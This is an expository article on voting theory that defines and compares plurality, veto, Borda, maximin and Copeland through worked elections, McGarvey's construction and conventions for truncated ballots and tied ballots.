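# Positional scoring rules, Borda, maximin and Copeland: definitions and comparisons

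## Ranked ballots, pairwise majorities and a worked election

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. In the standard case, an election with ranked ballots, each voter lists all the candidates from best to worst, and a voting rule picks a winner from these lists. Positional scoring rules give candidates points for their places on each ballot and add them up. Plurality, which counts only first places, is one such rule, and so is the Borda rule, whose points fall by equal steps from the top of the ballot to the bottom. Maximin and Copeland instead take the candidates two at a time, check which of the two more voters rank higher, and pick a winner from the results of these head-to-head contests.

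An example with 21 voters, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, shows why people disagree about who should win an election even when they know every voter's ranking. Three voters rank four candidates ABCD, five rank them ACBD, seven BDCA and six CBDA. A has the most first places, eight, but the other 13 voters all put A last. C would win a two-way race against anyone: 13 to 8 against A, 11 to 10 against B, and 14 to 7 against D. B loses only to C, by a single vote, and all 21 voters rank B above D. Scholars still defend both C and B. An argument the Marquis de Condorcet made in the 1780s favours C, because C wins every two-way race. An argument made by his contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda favours B, because it also counts how large each win or loss is.

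### Profiles, rules and ties

Each of the *n* voters casts a ballot that ranks all *m* candidates without ties. A profile is the list of these ballots. A voting rule is a function that assigns each profile a non-empty set of winners. If there is more than one winner, they tie.

That definition allows some strange rules, so theorists add conditions. A rule is anonymous if swapping the ballots of two voters never changes the winners, so only the number of copies of each ballot matters. It is neutral if swapping two candidates' names on every ballot swaps them in the result and changes nothing else. It has the Pareto property if y never wins when every voter ranks x above y. It is monotonic if a winner still wins after one voter moves that winner up the ballot without changing the order of the other candidates.

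Some legislatures deliberately use rules that are not neutral or not anonymous. Requiring a supermajority for constitutional change favours the status quo, so that rule is not neutral. A rule that requires the approval of two chambers is not anonymous, because swapping the votes of members from different chambers can change the result. Anonymity and neutrality are the usual minimum for choosing one person from candidates of equal standing. Plurality, Borda, maximin and Copeland are anonymous, neutral and monotonic, and they satisfy the Pareto property. Veto, the scoring rule that elects the candidate with the fewest last places, meets the first three conditions but can violate the Pareto property. If every ballot reads abc, a and b tie for the win because neither has a last place, although every voter prefers a to b.

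Monotonicity excludes a rule that people actually use, instant-runoff voting. Under this rule, the candidate with the fewest first places drops out, those ballots pass to the next name on them, and the process repeats until someone has a majority. William Zwicker gives an example in the *Handbook of Computational Social Choice* (2016), edited by Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues. Six voters rank abc, five cab, four bca and two bac. Candidate c drops out with five first places, c's ballots pass to a, and a wins 11 to 6. But if the two bac voters move a to the top, a loses, because b then drops out with four first places, b's ballots pass to c, and c beats a by 9 to 8.

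A voting rule that is anonymous, neutral and satisfies the Pareto property sometimes has to produce a tie. Suppose 36 voters face five candidates, and 12 of them rank abcde, 12 rank bcade and 12 rank cabde. Renaming a as b, b as c and c as a leaves the same ballots in the same numbers, so an anonymous and neutral rule must elect all of a, b and c or none of them. Everyone ranks a above d and e, so the Pareto property rules those two out, and the result is a three-way tie. Zwicker credits the general statement to Hervé Moulin, which is that with *m* candidates and *n* voters, if any whole number from 2 to *m* divides *n*, no rule with these three properties returns a single winner on every profile.

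Real elections need a way to break ties. Using a fixed order of the candidates violates neutrality, and letting a designated voter decide violates anonymity. A lottery treats everyone alike but leaves the outcome to chance. French electoral law prefers the older candidate, and a coin toss settled the 2013 mayoral election in San Teodoro in the Philippines. Theorists often study the whole set of tied winners or assume that no tie occurs.

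With two candidates, all of these rules coincide with majority rule, as Endriss (2024) notes in *Voting Rules*. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that majority rule is the only rule for two candidates that is anonymous, neutral and positively responsive. Positive responsiveness means that a candidate who wins or ties becomes the sole winner if one more voter switches to that candidate. Even an election with three voters and two candidates has eight possible profiles with three possible outcomes each, which gives 3^8 = 6,561 possible voting rules, and only majority rule meets May's conditions. Zwicker writes in the handbook of Brandt and colleagues that there is no completely satisfactory counterpart for three or more candidates. The choice between adding up points and following majorities therefore matters only when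 there are at least three candidates.

### Head-to-head majorities

A profile determines the result of every two-way race. To find the margin of x over y, take the votes x would get in a two-way race against y and subtract the votes y would get. In the 21-voter election, the margin of C over B is 11 − 10 = 1, and the margin of B over D is 21. The weighted majority graph has a point for each candidate and an arrow from x to y, labelled with the margin, whenever x beats y head to head. The majority graph has the same points and arrows but no margins.

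A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate head to head, and a Condorcet loser is one who loses to every other candidate. In the 21-voter election C is the Condorcet winner. A is the Condorcet loser, despite having the most first places. There can never be two Condorcet winners, since one of them would have to beat the other, but there may be none at all. Three voters are enough to show it:

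| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 3 | c | a | b |

Voters 1 and 3 rank a above b, voters 1 and 2 rank b above c, and voters 2 and 3 rank c above a. So a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each by two votes to one. Because these majorities form a cycle, they give the group no consistent ranking, even though each voter has one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces this observation, known as Condorcet's paradox, to Condorcet's *Essay* of 1785.

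Majorities in larger cycles can be much more lopsided. Zwicker extends the pattern to ten voters and ten candidates, where each ballot is the previous one with its last candidate moved to the top. Whichever candidate wins, nine of the ten voters prefer the same other candidate. If that candidate replaces the winner, a different group of nine prefers yet another candidate.

### Which patterns of majorities can occur

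Pairwise majorities can form cycles, and they need not satisfy any weaker consistency condition either. McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved that for any set of arrows between the candidates, with at most one arrow per pair, some profile has exactly that majority graph.

The proof is a recipe for ballots. Suppose there are five candidates, x, y, r1, r2 and r3, and the graph needs an arrow from x to y. Add two voters with these rankings:

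- x y r1 r2 r3
- r3 r2 r1 x y

Both voters rank x above y, which adds 2 to the margin of x over y. They disagree on each of the other nine pairs, so those margins don't change. This is because the first voter ranks x and y above all of the r's, the second ranks them below, and the two list the r's in opposite orders. Adding a pair of ballots like this for each arrow in the drawing completes the profile.

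The same method can also set the margins on the arrows. Five copies of the pair, for example, give a margin of 10. The margin of x over y equals *n* minus twice the number of voters who rank y above x, so every margin in a profile is odd if *n* is odd and even if *n* is even. A tie is a margin of zero, so it can only occur when *n* is even. Debord (1987), in *Caractérisation des matrices des préférences nettes et méthodes d'agrégation associées*, showed that this is the only restriction. As Holliday, Norman and colleagues (2022) state the theorem in *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting*, a weighted graph comes from some profile whenever all its margins are odd, or all are even, counting ties as even. For odd margins, the construction starts with a single ballot, which sets every margin to 1 in one direction or the other, and then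 adds McGarvey's pairs to make up the remaining even differences.

Anyone testing a voting rule that depends only on margins can therefore draw the graph first and trust that ballots for it exist. Nor can a defender of such a rule dismiss an awkward graph as impossible, though it may be rare.

McGarvey's construction uses more voters than necessary. Richard Stearns later showed that *m* + 1 voters are enough when *m* is odd and *m* + 2 when it is even, a result used in *Voting Profiles Admitting All Candidates as Knockout Winners* (2024). Paul Erdős and Leo Moser reduced the number to the order of *m*/log *m*. These results cover only the arrows, not prescribed margins. If the number of voters is fixed, they cannot produce every majority graph once there are enough candidates. Three voters can produce every tie-free majority graph on up to seven candidates, but not every one on eight. Five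 voters are enough for up to 12 candidates, but Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026), in *Tournaments not inducible by five voters*, found majority graphs on 22 candidates that five voters cannot produce. Brandt and Frank (2026), in *Recognizing k-inducible Digraphs is NP-complete*, proved that for any fixed number of voters, three or more, deciding whether they can produce a given graph is NP-complete, so no efficient algorithm is known.

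### An election with 36 voters

The election used to compare the rules has 36 voters and five candidates, a to e. Each string of letters below is a ballot, read from best to worst.

| Voters casting each ballot | Ballots |
|---|---|
| 5 | bcdea, aedbc |
| 3 | aecdb |
| 2 | dbcea, debca, baced, decba, ebcda, adceb |
| 1 | cabed, cdbea, aebcd, cebda, adbce, adbec, cebad, acbde, aebdc, cdbae, bdcae |

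Counting how often each candidate stands in each place gives the information that scoring rules need:

| Candidate | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 15 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 15 |
| b | 8 | 4 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| c | 5 | 6 | 14 | 4 | 7 |
| d | 6 | 7 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| e | 2 | 16 | 0 | 14 | 4 |

Candidate a divides the electorate, with 15 voters ranking a first, 15 ranking a last and hardly anyone ranking a in between. Few voters rank e first or last. Much of the support for the other three candidates comes from middle rankings.

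The head-to-head contests look like this, with each entry giving the margin of the row candidate over the column candidate:

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | −4 | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| b | 4 | – | 10 | −4 | −4 |
| c | 2 | −10 | – | 2 | 2 |
| d | −2 | 4 | −2 | – | 2 |
| e | −4 | 4 | −2 | −2 | – |

Most of the contests are close. A margin of 2 among 36 voters is a result of 19 to 17, and a margin of 4 is 20 to 16. Only b's win over c, by 23 to 13, is clear. Every candidate wins at least one contest and loses at least one, so there is neither a Condorcet winner nor a Condorcet loser. One cycle includes all five candidates: a beats d, d beats e, e beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. Three voters with the ballots bcade, cadeb and debac would produce the same majority graph, though not the same margins.

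The table of places and the table of margins come from the same ballots, but neither determines the other. The ten positive margins add up to 36 and can be rebuilt with McGarvey's pairs, with the r's in alphabetical order each time. Each pair of ballots supplies a margin of 2, so the result is another profile of 36 voters with the same head-to-head results. In the new profile, a has three first places instead of 15, and e has 14 instead of two. Two profiles can also have the same table of places but different margins. The ballots acb, bac and cba put each candidate once in each place, as the three-voter cycle above does, but their majorities form a cycle in the opposite direction.

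A rule based on places and a rule based on margins can therefore use quite different information, even when every voter's ranking is known and sincere. In the 36-voter election, plurality, veto, Borda, maximin and Copeland each elect a different candidate.

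## Positional scoring rules: plurality, k-approval, veto and Borda

A positional scoring rule turns every ballot into points. For an election with *m* candidates, the rule has a score vector (s1, s2, ..., sm). Each ballot gives s1 points to the candidate in first place, s2 to the one in second place, and so on down to sm for last place. A candidate's score is the total over all ballots:

S(x) = s1 × (first places of x) + s2 × (second places of x) + ... + sm × (last places of x)

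The candidate with the highest score wins. The entries can't increase from one place to the next, so a higher place never earns fewer points. They also can't all be equal, since all the candidates would then tie in every election.

The best-known rules have these vectors:

- Plurality: (1, 0, ..., 0)
- k-approval: (1, ..., 1, 0, ..., 0), with *k* ones
- Veto: (1, ..., 1, 0)
- Borda: (*m* − 1, *m* − 2, ..., 1, 0)

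Plurality is 1-approval, and veto is (*m* − 1)-approval. Giving a point to every candidate except the last has the same effect as taking a point away from the last, so *Positional Scoring Rules*, a documentation page for the voting software pref_voting, gives veto the vector (0, ..., 0, −1). Under Borda, a ballot gives each candidate one point for every candidate ranked lower.

Fox and Bruyns credit Nicholas of Cusa with introducing the Borda rule in the 15th century (*An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, 2025). Jean-Charles de Borda, a French mathematician and naval engineer, arrived at it independently more than 300 years later. His memoir on elections is in the French Academy of Sciences' volume for 1781, and Pattanaik traces the literature on positional rules back to that memoir (*Positional rules of collective decision-making*, 2002).

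Organisers often want first place to count for more than it does under Borda. In 2010, Formula One adopted a scale that gives the first ten drivers in a race 25, 18, 15, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1 points, so each race is treated as a voter. Ballots for Major League Baseball's most valuable player award list ten players, who get 14, 9, 8, 7 and so on down to 1, which is Borda with extra points for first place. Nauru elects its parliament by the Dowdall system, in which first place is worth 1 point, second place 1/2, third place 1/3, and so on down to 1/*m* for last place.

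### The 36-voter election under six scoring rules

In the 36-voter election, candidate b has eight first places, four second, 12 third and seven fourth, so b's Borda score is 4×8 + 3×4 + 2×12 + 1×7 = 75.

| Rule | Vector | a | b | c | d | e | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 15 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 2 | a |
| 2-approval | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 18 | 12 | 11 | 13 | 18 | a and e |
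| 3-approval | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 18 | 24 | 25 | 23 | 18 | c |
| Veto | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 21 | 31 | 29 | 31 | 32 | e |
| Borda | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 72 | 75 | 70 | 73 | 70 | b |
| Dowdall | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 | 20.25 | 16.75 | 15.07 | 15.83 | 14.30 | a |

The divisive candidate a wins under plurality but has the lowest score under veto. Candidate e has the lowest plurality score but wins under veto, with only four last places. The Borda scores are close, and b wins by two points out of 360.

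The Borda row is the sum of the four rows above it, because a first place earns a point under all four of those rules, a second place under three, and so on. Candidate a's 72 points, for instance, are 15 + 18 + 18 + 21. Every other scoring rule is also a weighted sum of the *k*-approval rules, apart from a constant that is the same for all candidates. The weight on *k*-approval is the drop in points from place *k* to the next place. Borda's drops are all equal. Under the Dowdall system with five candidates, the drops are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and 1/20, so plurality has more than 60 percent of the total weight, and a wins again.

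No positional scoring rule makes d the sole winner of this election. Let w1, w2, w3 and w4 be the nonnegative weights on plurality, 2-approval, 3-approval and veto. From the table, d's lead over b is −2w1 + w2 − w3, and d's lead over e is 4w1 − 5w2 + 5w3 − w4. Five times the first lead plus the second is −6w1 − w4, which is never positive, so d cannot be ahead of both b and e. At best, d ties for first, and only the vector (2, 2, 1, 0, 0), up to rescaling, produces that tie. It gives all five candidates 36 points.

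### k-approval and approval voting

Under k-approval, every ballot gives a point to the same number of candidates. Approval voting is a different rule, in which each voter decides how many candidates to approve and the candidate with the most approvals wins. A voter with the ranking aedbc might approve only a, or a and e, or everyone except c, so the profile of rankings doesn't determine the result under approval voting.

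Under approval voting, any candidate can win the 36-voter election, even if every voter who approves a candidate also approves everyone they rank higher. Candidate a wins if the 21 voters who don't rank a last approve everyone down to a, and the other 15 approve only their favourite. Then a has 21 approvals, while any other candidate has at most 20, because only voters who rank that candidate above a approve them. The same construction works for b, c, d and e.

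Zwicker notes in Brandt and colleagues' handbook that theorists disagree about what approving a candidate means. Some assume that a voter has a full ranking and must decide how far down it to approve, while others assume that voters simply like some candidates and dislike the rest.

### One vector for each number of candidates

A vector with five entries cannot score an election with six candidates. A scoring rule that works for any number of candidates *m* therefore needs a sequence of vectors, one for each *m*. The definition does not require these vectors to be related, so a rule could use veto for three candidates and plurality for four.

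Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Schnoor (2014), in *A Control Dichotomy for Pure Scoring Rules*, study sequences of scoring vectors without such jumps. They use Betzler and Dorn's concept of a pure scoring rule, in which deleting one entry from the vector for *m* candidates gives the vector for *m* − 1. Plurality, k-approval, veto, Borda and Dowdall are all pure. A rule that switches from veto for three candidates to plurality for four is not pure, because deleting an entry from (1, 0, 0, 0) cannot give (1, 1, 0).

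Two rules that agree for one number of candidates can also differ when more candidates enter. With four candidates, 2-approval is the same as 2-veto, which elects the candidate ranked in the bottom two on the fewest ballots. With ten candidates, 2-approval gives a point to two candidates on each ballot, while 2-veto gives a point to eight. Cechlárová and Schlotter (2026), in *Necessary President in Elections with Parties*, use two families of rules that generalise this contrast. Their short rules give points only to a fixed number of top places, however many candidates run. Their veto-like rules give equal points to every place except a fixed number at the bottom. Borda belongs to neither family, since each new candidate adds another distinct score.

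### When two vectors are the same rule

In his memoir, Borda gave 1 point for last place, 2 for the next, and so on up to *m* for first. Modern authors usually start from 0. Borda pointed out that the choice makes no difference if every voter ranks all the candidates.

The general version of this fact has a short proof. Take any positive number *p* and any number *q*, and replace each entry sk of a score vector by *p*·sk + *q*. Each of the *n* ballots ranks x exactly once, so x collects the constant *q* exactly *n* times. The new score of x is

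T(x) = *p*·S(x) + *nq*

The term *nq* is the same for every candidate and cancels when two candidates are compared:

T(x) − T(y) = *p*·(S(x) − S(y))

Because *p* is positive, x is ahead of y under the new vector exactly when x was ahead under the old one, so the winners and the order of the other candidates stay the same. In the 36-voter election, changing the Borda vector from (4, 3, 2, 1, 0) to (5, 4, 3, 2, 1) adds 36 points to every score, so b has 111 and d has 109.

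Multiplying every score by a positive number and adding a constant to every score are also the only changes that never affect who wins. Hemaspaandra and colleagues prove that if one vector of rational numbers cannot be turned into another this way, the two vectors produce different winners in some election.

Authors use this freedom to pick whichever version of a vector suits their purpose. Three versions are common:

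- **First entry 1 and last entry 0.** Borda with five candidates becomes (1, 3/4, 1/2, 1/4, 0). Doi and Nakamura (2026), in *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules*, use this form to compare how different scoring rules treat Condorcet losers.
- **Last entry 0 and whole numbers with no common divisor above 1.** Papers on computation favour this form, among them *The Complexity of the Possible Winner Problem over Partitioned Preferences* (2018). To reach it from the Dowdall vector for five candidates, multiply by 60 to get (60, 30, 20, 15, 12), then subtract 12 to get (48, 18, 8, 3, 0).
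- **Entries that sum to zero.** The Borda vector for five candidates becomes (4, 2, 0, −2, −4), which Zwicker calls symmetric. The average score is then always zero. In the 36-voter election b has 6 points, d has 2, a has 0, and c and e have −4 each. These numbers are also the sums of each candidate's head-to-head margins.

Hemaspaandra and colleagues found a problem with an assumption that earlier work made about the second form. Requiring the last entry to be 0 excludes no rule for a fixed number of candidates. But shifting each vector separately can break the link between one vector and the next, so some pure rules have no pure sequence in which every vector ends in 0.

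### Three candidates: a single number

With three candidates, fixing the first entry at 1 and the last at 0 leaves only s2, the score for second place, so each scoring rule corresponds to a number between 0 and 1. This number is 0 for plurality, 1/2 for Borda and 1 for veto. For any other vector, it is (s2 − s3)/(s1 − s3), which gives 1/4 for the Dowdall vector (1, 1/2, 1/3) and 3/10 for the first three Formula One scores.

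The number s2 determines how the rule treats divisive candidates compared with middling ones. Suppose every voter ranks y second, while x is first on some ballots and last on the rest. Then x outscores y exactly when the share of ballots ranking x first is greater than s2. Under Borda, x must be first on more than half of the ballots. Under plurality a single first place is enough, and under veto x can never outscore y.

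An example with ten voters from pref_voting shows how much can depend on this number. Three voters rank xzy, two xyz, one zyx and four yzx. The scores are:

- x: 5
- y: 4 + 3·s2
- z: 1 + 7·s2

Candidate x wins when s2 is below 1/3, y wins when it is between 1/3 and 3/4, and z wins when it is above 3/4. So plurality elects x, Borda elects y, and veto elects z. Nothing in the ballots favors one value of s2 over another. With *m* candidates, there are *m* − 2 such numbers to choose.

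### Truncated ballots

The proof of equivalence assumes that every ballot ranks every candidate, but real voters often rank only some of them. *The Computational Impact of Partial Votes on Strategic Voting* (Narodytska and Walsh, 2014) reports that in the Dublin North constituency in Ireland's 1992 general election, the median voter ranked four of the 12 candidates and only 8.3 percent of voters ranked all of them. That election did not use a scoring rule, but a scoring rule would need some way to deal with ballots like these.

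Narodytska and Walsh describe three conventions. Under rounding up, the ranked candidates get the same points as on a full ballot and the unranked ones get nothing. Rounding down instead counts from the bottom, so that the lowest ranked candidate gets one step more than the unranked ones. Under averaging, the ranked candidates get their full points and the unranked ones share the remaining points equally. With five candidates and the vector (4, 3, 2, 1, 0), the Borda points are:

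| Convention | Ballot ranks three candidates | Ballot ranks one candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding up | 4, 3, 2, then 0 each | 4, then 0 each |
| Rounding down | 3, 2, 1, then 0 each | 1, then 0 each |
| Averaging | 4, 3, 2, then 0.5 each | 4, then 1.5 each |

All three ways of scoring incomplete ballots are in use. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026), an empirical comparison of voting methods, uses rounding up, so a ballot that names only one of four candidates gives that candidate three Borda points and the others none. The Irish Green Party has elected its chair by rounding down, also known as the modified Borda count. Fox and Bruyns prefer averaging, which they credit to the philosopher Michael Dummett.

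Adding a constant to every score in the vector is harmless when all voters rank every candidate, but it can change the winner under rounding up, where unranked candidates get no points. Suppose there are three candidates and seven voters. Three voters rank only a, and four rank b first, c second and a last. With the vector (2, 1, 0), b beats a by 8 points to 6. With (3, 2, 1), a beats b by 13 to 12, because a gains a point from all seven voters and b gains a point only from the four who ranked b.

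This matters in practice because Fox and Bruyns start from (*m*, ..., 2, 1) when they round up, while many other authors start from (*m* − 1, ..., 1, 0). Two studies that both use Borda with rounding up can therefore get different winners from the same ballots. *Complexity of Manipulation in Elections with Top-truncated Ballots* (2015) gives unranked candidates the last entry of the vector instead of 0. Adding a constant to the vector then raises every candidate's score equally and does not change the winner, and the same is true of averaging.

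Fox and Bruyns object to both kinds of rounding because they let some ballots award more points than others. With five candidates and their vector, a full ballot awards 15 points, while a ballot with three names awards 12 under rounding up and 6 under rounding down. Under averaging, every ballot awards 15. But a ballot's total is a poor measure of its influence, since adding the same number of points to every candidate's score on a full ballot raises the total without affecting the result. The leads a ballot gives some candidates over others matter more. Under rounding up, a ballot with one name awards the fewest points, yet it puts its candidate as far ahead of every rival as the convention allows.

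In *The Borda class*, Terzopoulou and Endriss (2021) use axioms to choose between such extensions. *Voting with Partial Orders* (2024) extends plurality and veto to ballots that can leave any pair of candidates unranked.

### Tied ballots

Averaging also works for voters who rank some candidates as equals. Each tied candidate gets the average of the points for the places the tied group occupies. If a voter puts a first, b and c equal next, then d, then e, the Borda points are 4, 2.5, 2.5, 1 and 0. Averaging treats a truncated ballot as a tie for last place among all the unranked candidates.

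With this convention, Borda reproduces approval voting when voters only divide the candidates into those they approve of and those they don't. With five candidates, a voter who approves one candidate gives that candidate 4 points and the others 1.5 each. A voter who approves two gives them 3.5 each and the others 1 each. The gap is 2.5 points in both cases, and with *m* candidates it is *m*/2, however many the voter approves. Each approval is therefore worth the same, so the Borda winner is the candidate with the most approvals. Plurality with the same convention does not reproduce approval voting, because a voter who approves two candidates gives each of them only half a point.

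## Rules built on pairwise contests: maximin and Copeland

Copeland counts how many head-to-head contests each candidate wins, while maximin uses only each candidate's worst result. In the 36-voter election, Copeland elects c and maximin elects d, the only candidate that no positional scoring rule makes the sole winner.

### Maximin

Candidate x's support against y, written N(x, y), is the number of voters who rank x above y. A candidate's maximin score is its lowest support against any opponent, and the candidate with the highest score wins.

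In the 36-voter election, d gets 17 votes against a, 20 against b, 17 against c and 19 against e, so d scores 17. Candidates a, b and e each score 16. Candidate c gets 19 votes against each of a, d and e but only 13 against b, so c scores 13 and comes last.

Maximin is also commonly called minimax because it can be defined as electing the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest. On complete ballots without ties, the two definitions always pick the same winners. Every voter ranks either x above y or y above x, so N(x, y) + N(y, x) = *n*. The largest number of voters who oppose x in any contest is therefore *n* minus x's smallest support, and x's worst margin is twice the smallest support minus *n*. For d, these are 36 − 17 = 19 opponents and a margin of 34 − 36 = −2. The worst margin is −4 for a, b and e, and −10 for c.

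A Condorcet winner has only positive margins and every other candidate has at least one negative margin, so maximin is Condorcet-consistent. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2023) describes a maximin winner as a candidate closest to being a Condorcet winner, measured by how many voters would have to be added. Each new voter who ranks x first raises all of x's margins by one. In the 36-voter election, adding three voters who rank d first would make d the Condorcet winner. Candidates a, b and e would need five each, and c would need 11.

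Darlington (2016), in *Minimax Is the Best Electoral System After All*, credits maximin to Simpson in 1969 and Kramer in 1977, who suggested it independently. According to Holliday and Pacuit, it apparently coincides with Condorcet's own way of resolving a cycle when there are three candidates. Duncan Black published a different rule in 1958, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. It would elect b in the 36-voter election.

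### Maximin when ballots contain ties

The two definitions can disagree once voters may rank candidates as equals, because a voter who ranks x and y equal adds to neither N(x, y) nor N(y, x). Suppose nine voters cast these ballots:

- Three rank x and y equal first, and z last.
- Three rank z first, and x and y equal last.
- Two rank xyz.
- One ranks yzx.

Candidate x beats y by 2 to 1 and z by 5 to 4, and y beats z by 6 to 3. The versions of maximin that agree on strict ballots now elect three different candidates:

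| Candidate | Smallest support | Largest opposition | Worst margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| y | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| z | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| **Winner** | z | y | x |

Maximizing the smallest support elects z, who loses both contests. Six of the nine voters take no side between x and y, so both get little support in that contest, while every voter takes a side in z's contests. Minimizing the largest opposition elects y. Only maximizing the worst margin elects x, the Condorcet winner.

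In *Social Choice Rules Driven by Propositional Logic*, Camps, Mora and Saumell (2011) count an explicit tie as half a vote for each candidate. The two supports then add up to *n* again, and all three versions elect x. But Camps, Mora and Saumell count nothing for either candidate when a voter leaves both off the ballot, and they note that the version based on opposition can then fail to elect the Condorcet winner.

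Some authors use another version of maximin, called winning votes. It counts only the contests a candidate loses and measures each loss by the number of voters on the winning side. Losing 30 to 29 is then worse than losing 20 to 1, although it is much better when losses are measured by margin.

### Copeland

Under Copeland-alpha, a candidate gets 1 point for each head-to-head win, alpha points for each tie and nothing for a loss, where alpha is between 0 and 1. In the 36-voter election, c has three wins, a, b and d have two each, and e has one. There are no head-to-head ties, so c wins whatever alpha is.

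*Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2008) introduced the parameter alpha, the fraction of a point given for a tie, because authors used the name Copeland for different rules. Most give half a point for a tie, and some give none. The group stage of the football World Cup works in much the same way, with each match in place of a majority vote. A win earns three points and a draw earns one, which corresponds to an alpha of 1/3.

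The version with alpha equal to 1 is the oldest. Ramon Llull, a Catalan mystic and philosopher born in 1232, wanted a method for choosing abbesses, abbots and bishops. One of his texts, which Hägele and Pukelsheim rediscovered in 2000, gives both candidates a point when a contest is tied. In some settings he required the voters and the candidates to be the same people. He also let a voter prefer c to d, d to e and e to c, which a ranked ballot does not allow. The Church never adopted the method, and scholars forgot it for centuries.

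A. H. Copeland proposed the modern rule in a seminar at the University of Michigan in 1951. Endriss (2019), in *Voting Rules and Characterisation Results*, defines it with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, so a candidate's score is wins minus losses. This is the same rule as Copeland-1/2. If x has W wins, T ties and L losses, then W + T + L = *m* − 1, and so

W − L = 2(W + T/2) − (*m* − 1)

The right-hand side is twice the Copeland-1/2 score minus a constant, so both scores put the candidates in the same order.

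### An election that depends on alpha

Alpha has no effect when the number of voters is odd and all ballots are strict, because no contest can end in a tie. With an even number of voters, alpha can decide the election. Suppose two voters rank yxuv, one ranks uvyx and one ranks xuvy.

Three of the four voters rank y above x, and three rank x above u and x above v. All four rank u above v. The voters split evenly between y and u, and between y and v. The scores are:

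| Candidate | Wins | Ties | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| y | 1 | 2 | 1 + 2·alpha |
| u | 1 | 1 | 1 + alpha |
| v | 0 | 1 | alpha |

Candidate x wins if alpha is below 1/2, y wins if it is above 1/2, and they tie at exactly 1/2. Which of them should win depends on how one weighs x's two wins and a loss against y's one win and two draws. Llull's rule favours y, who is unbeaten, while Copeland-0 favours x, who has more wins. The choice of alpha also affects how hard it is to compute a successful manipulation.

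### Borda from the same contests

Borda belongs to the positional scoring rules, but the head-to-head results determine its winner too. Since x earns one point on each ballot for every candidate ranked lower, x's Borda score is the sum of x's supports against all opponents. Each support is half of *n* plus the margin, and x has *m* − 1 opponents, which gives

Borda score of x = (sum of x's margins + *n*(*m* − 1)) / 2

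In the 36-voter election, *n*(*m* − 1) is 144. Candidate b's margins are 4, 10, −4 and −4, which sum to 6, so b's score is (6 + 144)/2 = 75, which matches the count from the table of places.

| Candidate | Wins | Losses | Worst margin | Sum of margins | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 2 | −4 | 0 | 72 |
| b | 2 | 2 | −4 | 6 | 75 |
| c | 3 | 1 | −10 | −4 | 70 |
| d | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 73 |
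| e | 1 | 3 | −4 | −4 | 70 |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the rules treat c's loss to b. Copeland counts it as one loss, the same as a loss by two votes. Maximin scores c by this contest alone, which puts c last. Borda adds the margin of this loss to the margins of c's three narrow wins, and the total is still negative.

Two small changes to the ballots affect the rules' results differently. In the first, four of the five bcdea voters swap b and c, which shrinks b's win over c from 23–13 to 19–17. Every pairwise contest keeps the same winner, so c still wins under Copeland. Under maximin, c now ties with d because both have a worst margin of −2. Under Borda, c gains four points from b and wins with 74, ahead of d with 73.

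In the original ballots, c beats a 19–17. If the single cabed voter swaps c and a, that contest becomes an 18–18 tie. Candidates a and c then each have two wins, a tie and a loss, so c is no longer the sole Copeland winner. Under Copeland-0, b and d also tie with them for first. Maximin still elects d, and Borda still elects b. A single vote in a close contest can thus change the Copeland result, while a large shift in votes has no effect if every contest keeps the same winner.

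Darlington gives an example in which maximin elects the candidate Copeland ranks last. A village must choose one of three sites for a park, and mayoral candidates A, B and C each back a different site. A fourth candidate, D, wants more study. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by about 200 votes. Of the 605 voters, 302 rank D first and 303 rank D last, so D loses to each of the other three by one vote.

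Maximin elects D, the Condorcet loser. Copeland ranks D last, with no wins, and ties A, B and C for first. Darlington considers D the obvious winner because D would beat everyone if one voter moved D from last place to first, while any other candidate would need more than 100 voters to change their ballots. Someone who thinks that losing every contest should disqualify a candidate will reject D.

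### Fishburn's classes

In 1977 Peter Fishburn sorted voting rules by which summary of the ballots is enough to find the winners. Zwicker explains the three classes in the handbook of Brandt and colleagues:

- **C1:** it is enough to know who beats whom. Copeland is in this class.
- **C2:** knowing who beats whom is not enough, but knowing the margins is. Borda and maximin are in this class.
- **C3:** even the margins are not enough. Plurality and veto are in this class.

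The four-voter swap above proves that Borda and maximin are not in C1, because it changed the result under both rules without changing the winner of any pairwise contest.

Plurality is in C3 because its winner can change while all pairwise margins stay the same. Adding a ballot together with its reverse preserves every margin, since the two voters disagree about every pair of candidates, but it gives two candidates an extra first place each. For example, adding eight bacde ballots and eight edcab ballots to the 36-voter election leaves all ten margins unchanged, but b now has 16 first places to a's 15 and replaces a as the plurality winner. The same ballots give b and e eight more last places each, so d replaces e as the winner under veto.

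The margins and the number of voters together do not determine the plurality winner, since the 36-voter profile rebuilt earlier from McGarvey's pairs has the same margins but elects e under plurality.

Borda passes this test because a ballot and its reverse together give every candidate *m* − 1 points. It is the only positional scoring rule whose winners depend on the margins alone. Any other score vector has places *j* and *k* such that the drop in points just below place *j* is larger than the drop just below place *k*.

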